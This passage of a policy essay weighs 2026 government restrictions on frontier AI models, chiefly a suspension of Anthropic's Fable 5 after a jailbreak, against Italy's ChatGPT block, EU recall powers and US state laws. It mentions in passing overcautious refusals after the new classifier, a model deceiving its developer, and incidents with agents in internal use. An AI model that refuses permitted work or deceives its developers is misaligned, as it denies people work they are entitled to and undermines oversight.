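Microbiology has much better measurements of how restrictions affect scientists. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that no law prevented him from having them, so prosecutors had to rely on a wire fraud charge. Congress began to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens the following year. After anthrax spores sent through the mail killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession and added background checks, inspections and security requirements.

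Congress barred some people from this work, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction and citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent residents. This excluded far fewer foreigners than the June order. Everyone else could apply to register, and by the end of 2012 the government had registered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 people.

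Scientists worried that the rules would hinder the research needed to defend against these diseases. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tested this by studying papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus published before and after 2002. It compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules didn't cover.

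Several of the feared effects never appeared. The number of papers and authors grew, and more organisations worked together. Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, said there had been no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign of a few "gatekeeper" institutions taking over, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). The US Army even collaborated more. But authors entered and left the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research. Work with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the security case for excluding foreigners was weakest.

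The most striking change was in how much research a given sum of money produced. Morse reports these figures:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before the rules | Papers per $1 million after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

If the regulated subjects had declined only as much as *Klebsiella* research did, $1 million would still have paid for about 11 anthrax papers and 9 Ebola papers. The rules may account for much of the gap between these figures and the actual ones, but probably not all of it. Federal money for biodefence rose sharply after 2001, and new money tends to go into buildings and training before it produces papers. Morse also makes the sound point that the rules alone can't explain the higher cost, though he had some reason to defend them because he had helped to design the first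 version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The researchers in the study stayed in the field despite a heavy burden, which is a reason not to predict disaster. The finding is less reassuring for AI, because the government was paying for those scientists' research while it regulated them, whereas developers of frontier models mostly pay for their own safeguards. If a rule makes safety work several times more expensive and nobody covers the difference, developers may do less of it.

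### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Governments often can't find a company's failures without its help, so they promise lighter penalties to companies that report their own. The reasoning builds on Stigler's point that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected penalty of $100. In 1994 the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the state can charge people who confess slightly less than that $100. Confessing is then cheaper than risking the fine, the state saves the cost of an investigation, and the law deters almost as well as before.

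The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a scheme of this kind since 1995. It cuts or waives most of the penalty for companies that find a violation, report it promptly and correct it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

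In a second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later obeyed the rules better. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that EPA inspectors found, and the disclosed ones were typically minor. Companies may report minor violations, such as late paperwork, but not serious ones, such as a leaking tank.

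After June, Anthropic had good reason to fear that the regulator would use any flaw it disclosed against it. Anthropic promised to report serious jailbreaks, but under the settlement's public terms, each report gives the government grounds for another ban, and Anthropic gets no assurance in return. The government would have given up very little by promising developers that report a flaw promptly a fixed time to repair it, unless serious harm is imminent.

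### What the pressure achieved

The administration's defenders can fairly point out that the order got results. Within eighteen days, Anthropic had a new classifier, a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and a plan for wider government testing. It also announced a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks, and a team to watch for new reports around the clock. Some of this built on almost two years of earlier work with the government, and the company might have done the rest with a week's notice, but it hadn't done so before 12 June.

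The classifier led to extra refusals for users, though Anthropic did not say how many. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained of more restrictions on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions. The new classifier was aimed at Amazon's coding trick, so the biology complaints may have had another cause. If other public models can do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, as Anthropic's tests suggest, these users gave up some usefulness for very little extra security. They may have gained more from the other measures, because a good rating scale and earlier testing would also help with jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

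A blunt threat can also misdirect safety investment. A developer that fears a ban over any jailbreak, however trivial, will put its effort into visible refusals, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests. It may spend more on safeguards than before while doing less about the most serious attacks.

The damage to Anthropic also seems to have been bearable. Its revenue reportedly kept rising over the summer, and Reuters, citing a single source, put it above $65 billion a year by the end of July. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the suspension. But if a short ban costs a developer little, it will frighten developers less than the critics feared and also do less to make them careful. In the invented example, if a ban costs 20 units instead of 200, the safeguards in the top row save only 5 units, half of what they cost.

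The strongest reply to the critics is that spending on safety shouldn't exempt a developer from restrictions. A company can double its staff and still build something that doesn't work, and a rule that rewarded spending would favour the richest developers. Officials should give credit for safeguards that hold up when independent testers attack them, and for flaws that a developer reports and repairs quickly. Even the EPA's scheme excludes violations that cause serious actual harm. If a careful developer releases a model that strangers can easily turn into the best hacking tool in the world, the government should be able to take it offline the same day, however much the developer spent trying to prevent that misuse.

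## The criteria tested on other restrictions and laws

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks bad on almost every count. That means little if every other restriction looks just as bad, or if the tests merely list what people disliked about one order. Useful criteria should give different verdicts on different measures, including measures from before anyone had heard of Fable 5. The tests come down to seven questions:

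- Does the product add danger to what people could already do without it?
- Does the restriction reach the dangerous conduct and little else, and would a milder one do about as well?
- Has someone competent tested the danger, and have officials said what they found?
- Do officials treat equally dangerous products alike?
- Does the developer get a chance to fix the problem, beforehand or soon afterwards?
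- Does the developer know what would end the restriction, and can someone independent review it?
- Does the restriction give developers more reason to invest in safety, or less?

A measure can fail several of these criteria and still be the best one available. For instance, the grounding of American aircraft on 11 September 2001 gave airlines no chance to fix anything.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

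On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, which was then four months old. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the case began with press reports about a bug on 20 March that had exposed some users' personal data and chat queries.

The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists its four complaints: OpenAI didn't tell people what it did with their data, it had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, ChatGPT gave false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

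Anthropic could answer the complaint about Fable 5 by pointing to other models that could do the same thing. That answer wouldn't have worked for OpenAI, because misusing someone's data is just as wrong when another company does it. So the added danger from OpenAI's misuse of data was real, though much smaller than the danger from a cyberattack on a hospital.

Italy's block on ChatGPT addressed only some of the complaints. OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy, which kept Italian children off ChatGPT and stopped the collection of new data from Italian users. This did not affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used in training, and ChatGPT could still give a user in France false information about a person in Milan.

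The authority's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. In a message of 2 April, which Benedetto (2023) quotes on an Italian mailing list, Carlo Blengino complained that the order didn't explain why the matter was too urgent for the other members to meet. His complaint had some merit, since children had been able to use ChatGPT for four months. The full panel ratified the order on 8 April.

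After that the authority did much better. It met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April, and six days later it published Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order with nine numbered conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of them, and the block would lapse once it did. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
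- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice when they signed up or returned;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users opt out of that training, if it relied on its own legitimate interest instead of their consent;
- ask users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

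The other two conditions were an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. The order also specified the court OpenAI could appeal to and the deadline for appealing.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and had added a form that let people in the EU refuse to have their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. A child could get past the age gate by typing in a false age, but the other changes addressed the complaints.

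The block lasted about four weeks, ten days longer than the June order. Both began abruptly, but OpenAI had a list of what it needed to do by the twelfth day, whereas Anthropic never had a public one. The Garante also had a better record of treating companies alike. It blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

The authority's later penalty achieved much less. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. One violation was OpenAI's failure to run the campaign the authority had demanded in April 2023. The deadline for that campaign came after ChatGPT was available again, when the authority had lost most of its leverage.

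The court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. The judge held that the Garante, which had lawfully opened its case a month earlier, should then have handed it to the Irish regulator.

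The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the judgment doesn't settle whether the company broke the law or whether the fine was too high. It doesn't undermine the 2023 block either, because OpenAI had no recognised EU base then, and the judge noted that national regulators may take urgent provisional measures even when a lead regulator exists.

According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI. *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes the court's reasoning and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement, because a developer could break the rules when it first launches a product and then open an Irish office, which would prevent the first regulator from pursuing the case.

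The emergency block changed how ChatGPT worked within a month, while the fine had no effect, even though it followed a long investigation and a hearing. A regulator needs the power to apply its procedure, however careful that procedure is.

### What the block cost programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, tried to measure the block's effect on programmers' output using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France before and after the block, in a sample of over 8,000. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

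"Output" in that number means only publishing a new release of a piece of software, which users did on about 2.4% of days. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their total activity and two broader measures of their output didn't change significantly. Users without an affiliation showed no significant effect on any of the four measures.

One of the eight results passed the usual 5% significance test. If the block had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time.

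The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the block and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Their main measure was the share of days on which a user produced something, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

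Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or task) on a given day, though they had closed one on only about 1.4% of days before. The drop was larger among experienced users, those with accounts from before 2017, but it was only weakly statistically significant.

Less experienced users were somewhat more likely to produce something without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. The second result held up after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes. ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in early 2023, and beginners may have wasted time on mistakes they didn't notice. ChatGPT may also have distracted them, and the two effects can't be separated with this data.

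Kreitmeir and Raschky still warn policymakers about the economic cost of sudden bans, although their overall estimate is close to zero. But that estimate comes from a ban that programmers could work around. They kept GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy after the block. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide, a VPN couldn't restore access, and by 2026 companies had built such models into products that stopped working without them. Anyone who cites the 50% figure against a ban on AI is citing a result that Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced, but their newer result doesn't show that a ban would do little economic harm today.

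### The voluntary route in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a very different kind of control. It gives several agencies sixty days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

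All of this is voluntary, and the section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, but it doesn't ban such licensing. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement ten days later under export law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue if the government breaks its promise to keep the framework voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form".

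In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

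About twenty companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected a staggered release, but not limits this tight. The company said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It accepted the limits because it thought that was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

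It was right about the timing. After tests by CAISI, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

Critics think the official's description is false. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who says the government is turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". He argues that it is worse than an open licensing system, such as the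 Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. Nobody outside the White House knows what made Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough.

His argument about secrecy is strong, but he overstates the virtues of the FDA. In the same article he says that the agency has delayed drugs for political reasons, so a formal procedure evidently doesn't keep politics out. He also infers from the Fable case that companies can expect retaliation if they skip the voluntary tests. Yet he reports Anthropic's claim that it had worked with officials to test the model. If that is true, taking part didn't protect Anthropic, which is a worse lesson for developers than the one he draws.

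Whether a request is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and no company has refused such a request and released its model anyway. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and said that officials gave feedback on names it had proposed, which sounds milder than approving each customer. But a sensible company would treat the request as an order. The Fable order was two weeks old when the request became public. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted that order, he wrote of having worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. "Approve" was accurate, because Fable 5 did need official permission at that point, but any developer planning a launch would have noticed the word. In July the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau reminded companies that it had other tools if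 they didn't come forward.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's letters to book distributors as a system of censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. The commission had told distributors which titles it found objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. A police officer usually visited afterwards. A developer could try the same argument about an official request, as far as AI models count as speech, but it would have to testify that it felt threatened, and OpenAI said it did not.

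The request was still much better than the June order when judged by the seven questions. It came before release, so nobody lost a product they depended on. Government testers and OpenAI's engineers worked through the concerns together, and both sides expected a broad release within weeks.

The added danger was plausible too. Sol, the strongest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, seemed to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, but on 26 June only approved organisations could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was offline, so Sol might have been the strongest hacking tool an ordinary customer could buy. However, OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one.

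The request did less well on fit, because OpenAI held back all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest. It did worst on review. Officials published no findings or threshold, and because they maintained that they had decided nothing, a company or customer that disagreed had no decision to appeal.

### OpenAI's own limits on Astra

In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

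This restriction fits the criteria better than anything officials did in June. OpenAI had defined the threshold before it built the model, and it restricted the dangerous function while leaving the rest of the model on sale, so a student can still get help with an essay.

The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and can change its mind. It earns more from a looser limit, and a rival can ignore both the threshold and the tests. Astra also doesn't show that companies will behave this well when left alone, because OpenAI made the decision three months after the government took a competitor's models off the market.

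### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to take a dangerous model off the market, which Anthropic says it wants Congress to create in the US. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. The power covers general-purpose models, and the Act places extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

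Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office gather evidence by evaluating a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It must give the developer its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards.

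Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may again hold a structured dialogue first. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million; for a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The developer can answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

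Suppose Amazon had reported its finding about Fable 5 to the European Commission in August. The Commission's AI Office could have tested the bypass on Fable 5 and rival models, which would have settled most of the technical dispute. Anthropic could then have offered its new classifier as a commitment, and the Commission could have made it binding. The outcome would have been close to the real one, but with a written record, a test by someone other than the developer, and no shutdown.

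The text has gaps, though. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to its harshest measure, restricting or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is optional, and the article doesn't require a restriction to have an end date. The EU's general principle of proportionality should fill some of these gaps, but EU judges usually give officials wide discretion.

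The procedure may also be slow. Developers normally get at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, though the Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent. In June, a two-week comment period would have taken up most of the eighteen days that the suspension lasted. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model under Article 93 so far, and good rules are weak evidence of how officials will act under pressure. The June order also cited a regulation that looks reasonable on paper.

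### State laws that cannot stop a release

New York and California have taken a different approach. Both have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026), and these laws mostly require developers to disclose information.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within fifteen days, or within a day if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious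 injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

None of this allows the state to stop a release. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report Amazon's bypass, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires that somebody has been hurt or that a catastrophe has begun. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but Amazon didn't find that.

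The law does better on another danger, the use of models inside the companies that develop them. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from such use. The summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents arose largely from internal use, so this mild reporting law targeted that danger more closely than the export control did, although the summaries wouldn't have stopped the incidents.

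New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators first passed a tougher version in June 2025, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule, which the final version dropped, could have kept a model like Fable 5 off the market, though the developer would have judged the risk first and a court would have ruled on it later.

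SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, would instead have rewarded developers for voluntary certification. Under its original text, the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The bill does better on the safety investment criterion than any of the other laws, because it would have given careful developers an advantage over careless ones. But the certifiers would have competed for customers, and a developer might have chosen the most lenient one.

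The state laws reveal a problem with the criteria. A rule that does almost nothing passes nearly every test, because it burdens nobody, treats everyone alike and needs little evidence. People can use the question about fit to identify such a rule only if they take its first half seriously and ask whether the rule reaches the dangerous conduct. SB 53 is a good law for finding out about dangers, but it would produce paperwork and do little to stop the danger from a model that strangers could easily turn into a powerful weapon.

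Congress may replace some of these laws. Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Londoño wants a federal statute with clear limits on what officials may do, and points to a bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Judged by the seven questions, how much such a statute would improve on the current arrangement depends mostly on whether it also covers emergencies. If it covered only disclosure and overrode the states, officials who wanted to take a model offline would still use export controls.

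### The cases side by side

For the laws, the entries in this table describe the text, since nobody has yet used most of these powers.

| Case | Added danger | Fit | Evidence | Equal treatment | Chance to fix | Exit and review | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Disputed | Poor | Withheld | Doubtful | Disputed | No stated exit, little review | Unclear |
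| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Real but modest | Partial | Public, except on urgency | Fairly good | From the twelfth day | Good | Improved privacy |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Plausible | Fair | Withheld | Unclear | Good | Quick exit, no review | Unclear |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | Serious, by its own tests | Good | Mostly OpenAI's own | Covers one company | Not applicable | OpenAI decides | Good, if rivals follow |
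| EU power to restrict a model | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Strong powers to get it | Good | Usual but optional | Good review, no end date | Probably helps |
| California's and New York's laws | No finding needed | Narrow, but prevents little | Produces some | Good above the thresholds | Not applicable | Ordinary courts | Helps slightly |

The criteria distinguish between the cases. The June order does worst, the request to OpenAI does better, and the Italian block does better still, even though the order and the block both took a popular product away overnight and the block lasted longer.

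The columns don't matter equally, so counting the good entries in a row would be misleading. If a product adds no danger, even a perfect procedure can't justify restricting it. Procedure matters most when outsiders can't check the danger for themselves. The empty record is therefore a more serious flaw in the June order than the missing explanation of urgency is in the Italian one, since anyone could open ChatGPT in March 2023 and see that it didn't ask for their age.

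### Where the criteria conflict

Reviewing an order before it takes effect delays it. The Garante acted within ten days of the bug because one person could sign the order. If the full panel had needed to meet first, somebody might have asked why a four-month-old problem had become urgent, but the block would have come later. Instead, the panel checked the order nine days afterwards. The EU's procedure gives more weight to review, so it is better suited to a risk that builds up over months than to a jailbreak that is already spreading on social media.

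Narrow restrictions tend to be easier to evade. A block on Italian users spared everyone else, so anyone with a VPN could get round it. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 was almost impossible to evade, but it hit millions of people who posed no danger. The thresholds in the state laws involve the same trade-off. A limit of $500 million in revenue spares small companies, but it lets a small company with a dangerous model escape the heavier duties. Even the decision to hold back all three versions of GPT-5.6 can be defended on these grounds, since a cheap version may have inherited much of the expensive one's skill.

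Publishing the exact score that makes a model "covered" also lets developers train or test the model so that it falls just short. The NSA's classified threshold avoids this, but developers have to guess what it is, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. Officials could publish the kinds of ability they test for and keep the test questions secret, as examiners do.

Some of the verdicts depend on values that no test can supply, so people who agree about every fact could still disagree about the block on ChatGPT. Someone who regards privacy as a fundamental right, as it is in EU law, will think an opt-out form was worth four weeks without ChatGPT. But someone who thinks adults can decide for themselves what to type into a chatbot will object that a regulator stopped a whole country from using a new tool over a missing notice.

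The request to OpenAI is harder to judge. On its own, it did little harm, adding some testing and a thirteen-day delay to a product that nobody relied on yet. If officials make the same request for every strong model, the critics' objection becomes much more serious, because repeated small favours to the government would amount to a licensing system that Congress never voted for. A reasonable person could approve of what happened in June and July and still want a law to prevent it from becoming routine, which is roughly the position OpenAI took.

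## Whether a bad restriction weakens support for regulation

A badly chosen restriction may also make good ones harder to get. Some people who worry about AI risk feared this in June. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, complained of "growing politicization" and of misplaced intervention that would leave the world less safe. The June order could damage legitimate regulation in at least four ways:

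- people might conclude that officials are too clumsy to oversee AI at all;
- people might come to see safety as a pretext for punishing companies that officials dislike;
- later officials might copy the order and use the same power arbitrarily;
- companies might become less willing to let government testers examine their models.

### Critics who never wanted regulation

On the Sunday after the order, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticised it in a joint post. Both are sceptical of AI regulation in general. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes them as saying "this escalation of government intervention is nothing to celebrate", even for people who dislike Anthropic's regulatory strategy. They objected that the government was threatening every lab without saying when or why it would act,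 and predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models".

The releases since June show little sign of that, though outsiders would hardly notice one that a company quietly postponed.

The post is weak evidence that the order turned anybody against regulation, because Thierer and Chilson were already sceptical. It does show that the order gave sceptics a good example. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* uses the order to argue that controls without published criteria or notice discredit export controls in general. That discredit could spread to controls that work better, such as those on computer chips. Inspectors can count a shipment of chips by serial number and visit the buyer, but they can't do that with a model that people use over the internet.

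The order would have discredited oversight only if it had changed the minds of people who were open to oversight. It didn't change Representative Ted Lieu's. He signed the June letter that questioned Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the order, and still introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a month later. Anthropic also kept asking Congress for a power to block unsafe models after officials had taken down two of its own. Lieu and Anthropic had settled views and don't represent the public, but they were among the order's most prominent critics.

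### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The suspicion that safety was a pretext comes largely from an earlier dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

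On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage government systems, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation, the first for an American company, followed on 3 March.

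Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misread the procurement law. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three measures. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic would have backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon installed it. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

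The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the judges as saying that Anthropic hadn't shown that the dispute had made it speak less, and that some evidence suggested it had gained financially by refusing. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's worry that a model could shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

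The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well. But it held that a supplier can be a risk under the law it was applying without a bad motive. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in more. Lin thought this fear needed evidence that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model, and she found none.

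The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read the law too broadly. She argued that it doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems better for a law about sabotage, because a supplier who announces a restriction gives the customer a chance to buy elsewhere.

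Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But full courts grant very few such requests, so three cases in eight years are modest support for that prediction. The request was still pending in late November. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude.

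### Retaliation, and how to detect it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s. On 18 June it argued that the Pentagon's measures violated the First Amendment because officials wanted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. It made this argument to Lin in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the libertarian Cato Institute also joined.

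EFF was less sure about the export controls. It wrote that they took the administration's "war on Anthropic even further", but left open whether they were another punishment or "simply a misguided security measure". It also accepted that the dangers of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are rational and even-handed.

Officials have given only security reasons for the June order. David Sacks described the order as reluctant and said a repair would end it, which amounts to denying that officials were punishing anybody. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes this remark and a later one from November, when Michael said that Anthropic was a supply chain risk "just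 because" of its terms of service. The November remark supports the government's claim that the Pentagon dispute was about a contract, but Michael made it on television after a court victory, so it is weaker evidence than what officials wrote in February and March.

Lin had to decide whether the contract alone would have led to the same measures. Under the legal test she applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for a punishment, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have. The kinds of evidence she relied on are useful for the June order too.

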